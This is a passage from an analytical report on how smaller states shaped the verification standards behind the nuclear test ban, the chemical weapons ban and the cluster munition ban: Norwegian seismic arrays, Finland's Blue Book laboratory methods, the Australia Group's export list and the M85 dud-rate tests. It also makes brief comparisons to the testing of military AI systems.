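Swedes chaired the Group throughout its existence, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and Dahlman from 1983. Ringdal was scientific secretary for all 20 years and compiled the experts' separate papers into joint reports. He also directed NORSAR from 1977, and Norway submitted more than 100 working papers to the Group. Most of the detail about Norway's influence comes from Ringdal and two NORSAR colleagues, who emphasise their own institute's work. But North and Stead, who worked for the American contractor that ran the third test's data centre, also credit Norway with software for processing large arrays and estimating detection limits. The case fits Büthe and Mattli's view that states can gain influence in technical bodies by arriving early and well prepared.

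NORSAR began as an American project. In 1968, the United States and Norway agreed to build a large array in south-eastern Norway, where the geology is well suited to recording Soviet tests. The array, finished in 1970, had 22 groups of seismometers across an area 110 kilometres wide. Over the next two years, the United States contributed 8.3 million kroner to NORSAR and Norway's research council 0.22 million. The American contract for the array was worth $674,379 for the year that included the Group's first test, according to NORSAR (1985). Norway did pay for its two experts' work in the Group, according to NORSAR (1978).

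Relying on one foreign sponsor was risky. In 1976, the Americans decided to cut the array from 22 groups of seismometers to 7. NORSAR's staff persuaded them to leave some instruments free for experiments with much smaller arrays. These experiments led to NORESS, which the United States also mostly paid for. It opened in 1985 with 25 seismometers in an area about three kilometres across. It could automatically locate events up to 3,000 kilometres away, and other countries copied the design.

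Norway provided a suitable site and a place where rivals could meet. The 1968 agreement allowed open sharing of the data, and the Norwegians put the data centre outside the fence of their defence research institute to emphasise this openness. A leading Soviet seismologist attended a NORSAR seminar in 1971, and Chinese experts visited in 1986. Such visits would probably have been harder to arrange at an American military laboratory.

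Sweden hosted a data centre for the first two tests, but Norway could not afford to host one. The United States paid for the third test's centre, which employed about 50 people full-time and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Without that money, the test could not have been nearly as large. Drezner's argument that great powers decide whether a global rule succeeds is therefore partly right here, but the Nordic countries had considerable influence over how the system worked.

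### What went into the treaty

In December 1993, the Conference on Disarmament decided that the test-ban negotiators should take the Group's work into account. Many of its members then joined the expert group that designed the treaty's International Monitoring System. The negotiators adopted the division into primary and auxiliary seismic stations, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. They drew most of the primary stations from the third test. They also kept the single international data centre and the national centres that deal with it.

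The United States donated the software and documentation from Arlington, and the new centre in Vienna took over the daily bulletins on 20 February 2000. The Group's message format also remained in use, under a new name. The Vienna centre screens out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. That judgement is harder for countries without their own seismologists.

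The treaty also provides for 80 stations that detect radioactive particles or gases, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. With the seismic stations and 16 laboratories, the total is 337 facilities. Experts in these other technologies had little shared experience, so the negotiators first had to establish what each technology could achieve. A technology could therefore be included in the treaty without years of joint testing, but that testing gave the negotiators a seismic system that already worked. Finland had prepared for the chemical weapons talks in a similar way, by developing methods of laboratory analysis. The test-ban negotiators also considered a satellite system, but rejected it largely because of the cost.

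### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. It cannot enter into force until all 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear reactors when the negotiations ended have ratified it, so any one of them can delay it indefinitely. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Eight of the 44 states had still not ratified the treaty in November 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, raising the number to nine.

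A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the monitoring network anyway, and had certified 303 of its 337 facilities by November 2021. The network detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event until the treaty is in force.

India sent an expert to the Group's first session and Pakistan joined soon afterwards, but neither country has signed the treaty. Taking part in the technical work did not commit them to stop testing.

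Norway has nevertheless used the system. Its parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were in force, and NORSAR has given the government its own assessment of every North Korean test.

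## Chemical weapons: Finnish laboratory methods, the Australia Group and the chemical industry

Small and middle powers did much of the technical work behind the ban on chemical weapons. Finland developed laboratory methods for identifying chemical weapons agents. Australia persuaded exporting countries to license sales of ingredients on a common list, and later brought chemical companies into the treaty talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and, unlike the nuclear test ban, is in force with the United States, Russia and China as members.

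### Why Finland chose chemistry

Suomi (2011), in *Ulkopolitiikan ja kemian kädenlyönti*, uses the foreign ministry's archives to show that Finland's reasons were mostly diplomatic. Neutral Finland wanted a useful role between the Cold War blocs, and it had seen Sweden gain influence by offering technical expertise. In January 1971 Keijo Korhonen, a ministry official, proposed that Finland claim one field and concentrate its disarmament policy there. Chemical weapons suited this plan because negotiators had no credible way to verify a ban. A Finnish diplomat at the UN compared the subject to a lemon that Finland could keep squeezing for a long time.

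Finland's finance ministry ignored the foreign policy arguments for the project. The chemists argued more practically that nerve agents are chemically similar to phosphorus-based pesticides, so the same methods could measure pesticide residues even if no treaty was ever agreed. The foreign ministry also announced the project abroad before it had any funding, which made it embarrassing to back out. Finland did not belong to the Geneva disarmament conference, so Sweden's Alva Myrdal presented the Finnish plan there in July 1972. Five laboratories officially began work on 1 March 1973, and the planners expected the project to take two or three years.

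### What the Blue Books standardised

To identify an unknown chemical in a mixture, a laboratory usually separates the mixture first. A gas chromatograph carries the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube, and different substances come out at different times. A mass spectrometer then breaks each substance into fragments and measures their masses. A chemist can compare the resulting pattern with that of a known reference sample. But the timing depends on the tube, the temperature and the gas flow, so two laboratories with different settings can get different readings from the same soil sample. Choosing common settings is a coordination problem, much like the seismologists' choice of data formats.

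The Finnish chemists prepared reference compounds and recorded how each behaved under fixed, repeatable conditions. They collected data on nearly 150 agents and their breakdown products, then proposed their techniques to the Geneva conference as the basis for an international standard. Their first large report appeared in 1977. In 1994 the project became a permanent institute at the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN). By then the chemists had published 22 volumes, known as the Blue Books, according to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*.

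The last of the original volumes collected recommended operating procedures. Each procedure describes part of the analysis, such as preparing a soil or water sample, running the instrument or reporting the result, in enough detail for another chemist to repeat it. The University of Helsinki's *The New Blue Book* lists similar topics for the 2017 edition, along with method validation, which means showing that a procedure detects what it should.

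Several volumes report on inter-laboratory comparisons, also called round-robin tests. An organiser adds known chemicals to a set of samples and sends the same set to several laboratories without telling them which chemicals it added. If one laboratory misses a chemical that the others find, it has probably made a mistake, but if most of them miss it, the method probably needs work. The Finnish project tested its procedures on simulated samples from a military site in 1992 and on water and soil in 1993.

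The work gave Finland better access to the negotiations. In 1979 Finland became the first outside country with the right to attend all the Geneva conference's meetings on chemical weapons, including the informal ones. Both superpowers praised the project there, although they were still years away from agreeing on a treaty.

### How the OPCW tests laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty from The Hague. When it needs an independent analysis of a sample from an inspection or a suspected attack, it turns to national laboratories that it has designated for the purpose. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives the conditions. A laboratory must have:

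- accreditation for this kind of analysis under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent;
- taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests;
- scored three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests.

A proficiency test is a round-robin test in which the laboratories are graded. In the one that ended in March 2026, a South Korean military laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, a Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the answers, and 25 laboratories were graded (OPCW 2026). A laboratory got an A for identifying and properly documenting all seven chemicals, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for three or fewer. Twelve laboratories got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D.

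Laboratories must support each identification with sufficient data. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its supporting data were insufficient for all of them. Nine of the 13 laboratories that missed an A lost a point on the same chemical, which they had found but could not document well enough. The rules require identification by at least two techniques, one of them spectrometric, within 15 days of the samples' arrival (Suomi describes these terms for designated laboratories generally). The rules need to be strict because a finding may support an accusation against a government, which will look for any weakness in the evidence.

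The tests disrupt even experienced laboratories. VERIFIN stops all other work when the six unknown samples arrive, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual*. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, works to the same deadline. Its lead scientist for the tests says in Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* that the team gets "a little anxious" beforehand.

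A designated laboratory that fails a test may lose its status or have it suspended. Either way, the OPCW stops sending it real samples, though it can still do some other work. A laboratory that makes an error in a test must report the cause and the remedy before it may enter the next one. In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, four of them under suspension. Judging by the published grades, the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so even laboratories in rich countries with long experience can fail.

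Defence ministries that cannot check a developer's claims about an AI system could borrow part of this approach by grading test centres as well as systems. But they would need test material with known answers. A chemist who puts seven chemicals into a sample knows what it contains, whereas officers may disagree about whether a blurred vehicle in a drone image was a legitimate target.

### Who uses the Blue Book

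None of the OPCW's three conditions requires a laboratory to follow the Blue Book, so laboratories can use other methods that get them through the test. But the book makes passing easier. In *Foreword to Abstract Book*, Timperley (2017), writing as chair of the OPCW's scientific advisory board, described the Blue Book's procedures as a basis for accrediting designated laboratories and a help to those seeking designation. In a chapter of the 2017 edition, *A review of spiking chemicals*, Norman and Johnson (2017) covered the chemicals in the first 40 official tests, but said the chapter was not meant as "an easy route to pass".

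VERIFIN published new editions in 2011, 2017 and 2023. The latest has 1,293 pages and is the work of more than 100 authors and reviewers from about 30 laboratories. The contributors include two Chinese military laboratories, the US Army's chemical and biological centre, and government laboratories in India, Singapore and Malaysia. No Russian laboratory is listed, although both of Russia's designated laboratories do well in the OPCW's tests. No laboratory from Africa or Latin America is listed either, although Timperley had hoped in 2017 that more regions would contribute.

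The University of Helsinki says that most laboratories specialising in chemical warfare agents own a copy of the book. The university publishes it and may exaggerate a little, but the range of contributors makes the claim believable. The book also has readers outside the treaty. Chemists in Israel, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it, call the volumes "Blue Bibles", according to *Brief in English*, an article in the Finnish student newspaper Ylioppilaslehti.

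Finland also paid to train chemists to use its methods. Finland's foreign minister said in a speech that VERIFIN had trained more than 900 chemists from 133 countries by October 2013 (Tuomioja 2013, *Finland and Arms Control*). The foreign ministry provided most of the institute's money. Free training lowers the cost of adopting a standard, and these trainees learned the work from the people who edited the manual.

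### The Australia Group's common list

Laboratory analysis helps mainly after someone has made or used a chemical weapon, while export controls are meant to keep the ingredients, called precursors, from reaching the maker. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the precursors through legitimate trade. Several countries began to require export licences, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia therefore invited the countries with controls to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended.

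A country that refuses to sell a chemical loses the business, and its refusal achieves little if another country fills the order. The Australia Group addressed this problem in stages. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, it began with a core list of five chemicals. From 1986 it also had a warning list of 35, which governments shared with their chemical companies, asking them to report suspicious orders. The warning list had grown to 50 by 1989, and in 1991 members agreed to put all 50 under export control. Members also began to notify one another of licence refusals in 1989. In 1993 they adopted a "no undercut" policy, under which a member should not approve a sale that another has refused without first consulting that member.

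Bob Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, drafted the original list, according to *The Australia Group at 40*, by the historian David Lee in Pearls and Irritations. Australia has chaired the Group ever since, and its foreign ministry provides the secretariat. The Group has no treaty or charter. Members apply the list through their own laws and decide on each licence themselves.

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how the list is now changed. Technical experts discuss new developments, and licensing and policy officials then consider proposals against published criteria. They decide by consensus, either at a meeting or through a "silence procedure", in which a change takes effect if no member objects by a deadline.

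In February 2020, for example, officials meeting in Bratislava provisionally accepted 24 more precursors, which joined the list after no member objected by the 28 February deadline. The United States added them to its own regulations on 17 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) also applies the controls to mixtures containing at least 30% by weight of any of the chemicals, which gives exporters a threshold they can measure. The bureau, which administers American export controls, had earlier identified the same 24 chemicals as a security concern, so the Group's list can spread a great power's priorities as well as Australia's.

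The European Union and each of the Australia Group's 42 member countries can block a change to its control lists, but Brockmann finds that the group has agreed on changes more consistently than the other three multilateral export control groups. It is the only one of the four without Russia. A consensus rule is much easier to work with in a group that chooses its own members than in a body open to all countries.

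### How countries outside the Group came to copy it

Only Mexico and India have joined the Australia Group since 2007. Non-members can formally declare that they follow its rules, but Kazakhstan was the only one to do so until Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025 (Australia Group, 2026).

Many countries outside the Australia Group use its control list. Singapore and the Philippines, for instance, have adopted its chemical and biological lists. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have effective export controls. Many governments had to write a control list from scratch, and the Australia Group's was public and already in use. According to Brockmann, most of the countries that have since introduced controls use some version of it. Some consult it directly, while others adopt the EU's list of dual-use goods, which incorporates it. The EU and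 the United States run training programmes that help them do this. Strict controls may also benefit a country commercially, since some research suggests that they make it a more trusted partner for trade in advanced technology.

The Security Council's binding rule on export controls thus created demand for a technical list, which the Australia Group already had. Australia could not have obliged a hundred governments to control exports on its own.

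### The complaint about a suppliers' club

Many developing countries object that a self-selected group of mostly rich exporters decides in private what everyone else may buy. An article in the Indian journal CBW Magazine (2008) accused the Australia Group of having "always searched for legitimacy and the rationale for its existence". During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that Article XI, which protects trade and technical cooperation for peaceful purposes, would leave no room for separate export barriers among the treaty's members. The Australia Group replies that Article I forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that exporters meet this duty through licensing.

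The historical record partly supports the critics. In July 1989 a British minister told Parliament that governments had imposed export controls "pending the achievement of a comprehensive ban" (Hansard, 1989). When the ban took effect in 1997, the Group decided to continue. Its members could reasonably say that a treaty does not stop every state or terrorist group from looking for ingredients, but that differs from the earlier justification.

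It is harder to say how much legitimate trade the controls prevent. The American bureau expected the 2020 additions to produce no more than 25 extra licence applications a year. That suggests a small burden, but the estimate counts only paperwork for American exporters and leaves out buyers who gave up or never asked. The benefits are just as uncertain. Lee suggests judging the Group by imagining a world without it, which is a weak test. Syria still had enough chemical weapons for a large attack near Damascus in 2013.

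The dispute continues at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. China proposed them, and many states understood them as criticism of the export control groups. Every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. India, a member since 2018, abstained each time rather than voting against them. Kazakhstan, which had promised to follow the Group's rules, voted for all three. A government can evidently find the list useful and still resent how others wrote it. Later coalitions have met the same objection over computing technology.

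### Bringing in the chemical industry

Arms control had seldom affected private companies directly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report for the US Congress, mentions inspections at missile factories as one of the few exceptions. A chemical weapons ban was bound to affect many more firms, because some chemicals are used in both weapons and everyday products. Companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A competitor might be able to work out how a firm makes its best-selling product from a reactor sample or a brief look at its production records.

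Australia tried out inspections before asking other countries to accept them. In June 1986 it submitted a working paper to the Geneva conference on a trial inspection in its chemical industry, according to the archive CBW Events. A trial like this lets officials learn what an inspector needs to see and lets the company say what it wants to keep confidential. Prime Minister Bob Hawke later cited the trials as an example of how cooperation with industry could help solve the treaty's technical problems.

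Hawke was speaking at the opening of a conference in Canberra in September 1989, where chemical companies and governments met to discuss the ban. Accounts put the number of governments at between 65 and 70. Hawke (1989), in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, appealed to the companies' own interests. He argued that credible verification would let honest traders make and sell chemicals freely for civil purposes, and that without it they would remain under suspicion and might face discrimination.

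The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers agreed at a conference to support a treaty banning chemical weapons. Australia's chief industry delegate called it the first statement the global industry had ever made on anything. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had negotiated privately for months, after earlier disagreements over inspections. The last holdouts were developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth. Iran and Iraq joined the agreement a year after the end of their war, in which Iraq had used chemical weapons. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference.

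The treaty talks continued for several more years. In March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft text in Geneva to speed them up. Lee credits Mathews, by then scientific adviser to the Australian team, with drafting technical annexes for the treaty, including the lists of chemicals, and with widening the range of industrial plants open to inspection. Lee's account concentrates on Australians, and other delegations also worked on these rules. But Mathews's career fits Haas's theory of expert influence well, since he helped write both the export list and the treaty's lists.

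The finished Convention accommodates many of the companies' worries:

- It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their risk and their civilian use, with lighter inspections for those that industry uses in large quantities. A routine inspection can last up to 96 hours at a plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals, but only 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant, unless both sides agree to extend it.
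- A separate annex sets rules for how the OPCW must handle confidential information.
- When one member demands a special inspection of another, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to check samples only for the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. In return, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

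The restriction on sample analysis is clever because inspectors get their answer without learning what else is in the sample. A similar arrangement might suit companies that refuse to hand over an AI model but would let an outsider run an agreed test on it. It is hard to establish how much of this came from the Australian government, since governments with military secrets wanted similar protection. The industry remained supportive, however. *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink* (van Sloten, 2018) reaffirmed the support of an international association whose members account for more than 90% of chemical sales.

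### Why the great powers accepted the standards

The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest stockpiles, and only they could decide to give them up. In a speech to the UN the week after the Canberra conference, President George H. W. Bush proposed eliminating chemical stockpiles, which Hawke (1989) welcomed. By then Finland had been publishing its methods for twelve years, but there was still no treaty that used them. This supports Drezner's view that the great powers decide whether a global rule exists. But when they did agree, much of the laboratory work was ready, and it came from a neutral country, whose methods Washington and Moscow could probably accept more easily than each other's.

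The United States, Russia and China also gave up little by accepting the laboratory standard. Each has two designated laboratories, so none has to depend on Helsinki. In *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, calls its designated facility a "sovereign capability". The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that the organisation does not reveal which laboratories contribute to a particular investigation. This secrecy makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as the work of a hostile government.

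The export list suited the United States because it discouraged allies from selling what American firms could not. Washington could veto any change and proposed several of the Group's early procedures, including the notices of refused licences. Russia and China never joined, but the list still spread to other countries. The American chemical industry's main association, with 175 member companies, had backed the ban in Canberra. Had the industry opposed the treaty over inspections, it might have been the most effective opponent in Washington.

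Russia accepts the laboratory tests, and both of its designated laboratories earned A grades in the test that ended in March 2026. Three months later, the Australia Group deplored the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine on the battlefield and called on Russia to comply with the Convention. Three OPCW reports had already confirmed this use.

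## Landmines and cluster munitions: technical definitions agreed without the major military powers

Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 each gave up on a forum where any state could block a decision, and negotiated a ban with willing governments instead. Canada's initiative led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, on anti-personnel landmines, and Norway's led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, though all three had accepted the chemical weapons ban.

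### Leaving the consensus forum

Both initiatives grew out of frustration with the CCW, which now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but still allowed armies to lay them. An anti-personnel mine had to give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. At least 90% of the mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days.

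In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa by December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines. Austria wrote the first draft. The final negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text when it asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

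The treaty bans any mine designed to explode when a person touches it or comes near, even if the mine would later destroy itself, and sets no reliability figures. It allows mines designed for vehicles and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. An inspector can usually apply this definition by examining the trigger, whereas checking a one-in-1,000 failure limit would mean testing thousands of mines. The definition still leaves room for dispute about anti-vehicle mines that are sensitive enough for a person to set off.

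Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over an area. Some bomblets fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In November 2006, 25 CCW members called for an agreement to prohibit the types that pose serious humanitarian hazards. Britain negotiated with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, then offered one more expert meeting instead. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history that Norway paid for, describes how Norway then announced its own conference and the American delegate said Washington was "disappointed".

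Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 governments negotiated the final text in Dublin in May 2008, according to the *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. Several of these governments had a lot to lose, since cluster shells made up 40% of Norway's artillery ammunition, and Britain, France and Germany also had stocks.

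### The M85 bomblet in tests and in Lebanon

Few governments at the talks defended the oldest cluster munitions. Governments disagreed about newer ones with a self-destruct device, which is meant to explode the bomblet if its main fuze fails. Some states proposed allowing any type that failed less than 1% of the time, and their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet that several European countries also made or stocked. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would fail.

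In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared figures like these with what clearance teams found after a war. Colin King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and campaigned for the ban. Norway's foreign ministry funded the study.

In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel and counted 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% with a weaker propellant charge and 1.47% with a stronger one, so the same bomblet could meet or miss a 1% limit depending on the charge.

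Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon the same year. The researchers had enough evidence to calculate failure rates at three sites, and got at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The sites came from a list of places where people had already found unexploded bomblets, so the sample would have excluded strikes that left none. But King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the figures. Selection alone also seems unlikely to explain the gap. One plot 50 metres square held about 20 duds. At a 1% failure rate, that would have taken some 40 shells, each carrying 49 bomblets, all landing on that plot.

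The test results help to explain why the self-destruct device did so little. As an M85 spins, a small slide arms it by moving the detonator into line with the striker. If the slide doesn't move far enough, neither the main fuze nor the self-destruct device can work. Of the 104 duds in Norway, 95 had never armed. Because the main fuze works well on hard ground, the self-destruct device was needed only 35 times in the trial, and the device failed in nine of those cases. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. In mud or thick vegetation, the main fuze would fail more often, and the army would depend much more on a device it had barely tested.

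Even a fair test needs a large sample. If 1% of bomblets fail, the chance that *n* of them all work is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 299. A manufacturer therefore needs 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If it tests 10,000 bomblets, it can have at most 83 duds. Either result applies only to the conditions of the test. When asked at a 2007 meeting in Montreux why Norway didn't test on more realistic ground, Dullum replied that doing so regularly would give Norway a big problem with unexploded bomblets.

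Governments could also lower their reported failure rates by changing what they counted. Germany had proposed a limit based on "dangerous" duds, meaning only those that had armed. Suppose 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail and 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7%, which would pass a 1% limit. Norwegian scientists put 133 unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected nothing to happen, but 32 exploded.

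An army could likewise meet the error limit in the hypothetical target-recognition standard described earlier by leaving out vehicles it was unsure how to classify. The standard would therefore have to define the counting method as strictly as the percentage.

The researchers presented their findings in Vienna in December 2007, at a conference for which 138 states had registered. Borrie thinks the study perhaps had more immediate impact than any other during the negotiations, because governments that wanted to keep such bomblets now had to prove them safe. He attended the talks, and Norway funded both his book and the study, but the later negotiations support his view. Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland went on defending self-destructing bomblets in Wellington, with little success. During the Dublin conference, the British government then said it would work to ban cluster bombs that caused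 unacceptable harm, and it accepted a text that outlawed the M85. It also had other reasons to give way, as retired generals had published a letter against the weapons and nearly 80% of people in a poll commissioned by campaigners wanted Britain to support a ban.

### The five criteria in Article 2

Before the Vienna meeting, the states leading the process circulated a draft that banned every munition with explosive submunitions. The draft left spaces (a), (b) and (c) blank for exceptions, and any government that wanted one had to propose and defend it. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired this part of the talks, questioned delegations in open meetings and often asked King for a technical opinion.

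The final definition covers submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, meaning that a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

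Most of this came from a Norwegian proposal in the first week at Dublin. In Wellington, Dullum had suggested a weight limit to simplify the definition and close loopholes. MacKay's first compromise text left the weights out because some delegations seemed unsure what they were for, and Norway brought them back the following week with a written explanation. France supported Norway because the 20-kilogram ceiling would put its APACHE runway-attack weapon outside the definition. Both countries also wanted to protect BONUS, a French-Swedish artillery shell with two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles.

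A BONUS submunition scans the ground as it falls, using a laser to measure an object's shape and an infrared sensor to measure its heat. If the object is too tall, too low or too wide, or has the wrong heat pattern, the warhead should not fire. The German SMArt 155 shell works similarly, with radar and infrared sensors. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) turns the treaty's definition into a nine-step test and applies it to several such weapons. The table shows the results for three of them and adds data on the M85 shell from King and colleagues.

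| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Seeks a single target | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes | Self-deactivation unconfirmed | Banned |
| M396 shell with M85 bomblets (Israel) | 49 | 0.29 kg | No | No | Banned |

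BONUS also meets the criteria. Textron, the maker of the American weapon, argued that it avoided the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions because it attacked individual targets and had several features to make duds harmless. The company had a point about how the weapon worked, but it contained four times as many submunitions as the limit allowed, and each was 600 grams too light. The negotiators chose limits that their own countries' most modern weapons could meet, and no American delegation was there to object. The limits were still strict, and Spain failed in an attempt late in the conference to exempt submunitions with electronic fuzes.

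Many developing countries, including Lebanon, Zambia and Costa Rica, wanted no exemption, and there was a formal proposal to delete the paragraph. Campaigners had brought a banner to Dublin that read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", and some were angry when their own negotiators accepted the Norwegian proposal. The negotiators replied that it banned practically every weapon of this kind then in service. They could also point to the paragraph's opening words, which tie the criteria to avoiding "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". If an exempt weapon caused such harm, a government could argue that it was illegal.

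The negotiators exempted two weapons with no combat record, BONUS and SMArt 155, even though the M85 study had shown how little test results could be trusted. According to Jenzen-Jones, neither had been used in war even by 2021. Proving a low failure rate by firing the 150 SMArt shells needed for 299 submunitions would have cost between $7.5 million and $9 million, at the price of $50,000 to $60,000 a shell quoted in 2002. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions for far less. The criteria limit how many duds a shell can leave, but don't guarantee that any particular submunition works.

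The exemption criteria also set no standard for recognising targets. A submunition has to detect and engage "a single target object", but no clause limits how often that object may be civilian. Jenzen-Jones notes that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. These weapons select targets without a human decision, so they fit the Red Cross's description of autonomous weapons. A humanitarian treaty exempted them largely because they were more selective than the weapons they replaced.

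States have since written the criteria into national law. Britain's statutory *definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) repeats them word for word, and the Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) contains nearly the same list. A prosecutor in either country can apply the criteria without showing that a weapon is inhumane.

### Standards for clearing mines

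Both treaties give members ten years to clear contaminated land, with extensions if they need them. At a conference in Denmark in 1996, specialists proposed common rules for deciding when land counts as clear, and the UN issued the first version in 1997. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which Switzerland set up and largely funds, helped the UN rewrite the rules as the International Mine Action Standards in 2001 and manages their revision. UN agencies, national authorities, demining charities, companies and donors sit on the review board.

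The clearance standard requires deminers to remove every explosive hazard from a defined area to a set depth. Early editions set a minimum depth of 13 centimetres for mines laid in an ordinary pattern, because that was roughly as deep as most metal detectors could find them. Other standards in the series cover the accreditation of demining organisations and the inspection of their work.

No state has to follow these standards, but deminers depend on outside money. Donors make compliance a condition of their grants, the UN writes it into contracts, and governments of mined countries base national rules on the standards. The UN came to manage or support demining programmes in more than 40 countries and territories, according to Borrie, so a contractor that ignored the standards would have lost much of its market. The United States, for many years the largest donor, has supported the standards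 without joining the Mine Ban Treaty. Accepting them puts a great power at no military disadvantage and helps donors compare contractors' work.

Buyers of metal detectors had a similar problem, since a detector that works well in sand may give constant false alarms in iron-rich soil. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy brought manufacturers, laboratories and deminers together to write a common test method, which the European standards committee CEN published in 2003 as CWA 14747. The tester measures the greatest distance at which a detector reliably signals a standard metal target, in air and then in soil. In blind field trials, operators who don't know where the targets are search for them, and the tester counts the targets they find and their false alarms. The participants could approve the document themselves, without the national votes that a full European standard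 needs.

Researchers used the method to compare detectors in Laos, Mozambique and Croatia, and the UN standard on equipment testing refers to it. It has no universal pass mark, but an agency can use it to get comparable results from every bidder and then choose the detector that suits its own soil. Defence ministries could similarly agree on how to measure recognition errors, even if they never agreed on how many were acceptable.

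### Producers outside the treaties

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties. They preferred to deal with cluster munitions in the CCW, whose members negotiated for almost seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text.

America's allies worried that they could be prosecuted for fighting alongside American forces. Before the Dublin conference, a State Department official warned that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". The conference responded with Article 21, which lets members take part in joint operations with states that still use cluster munitions. That made it much easier for NATO countries to sign, but it also eased the pressure on the United States to change.

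American policy changed for a while. A few weeks after Dublin, the Pentagon said that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less, the kind of threshold that the Oslo negotiators had rejected. Congress applied the same limit to exports. The Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, before it took effect.

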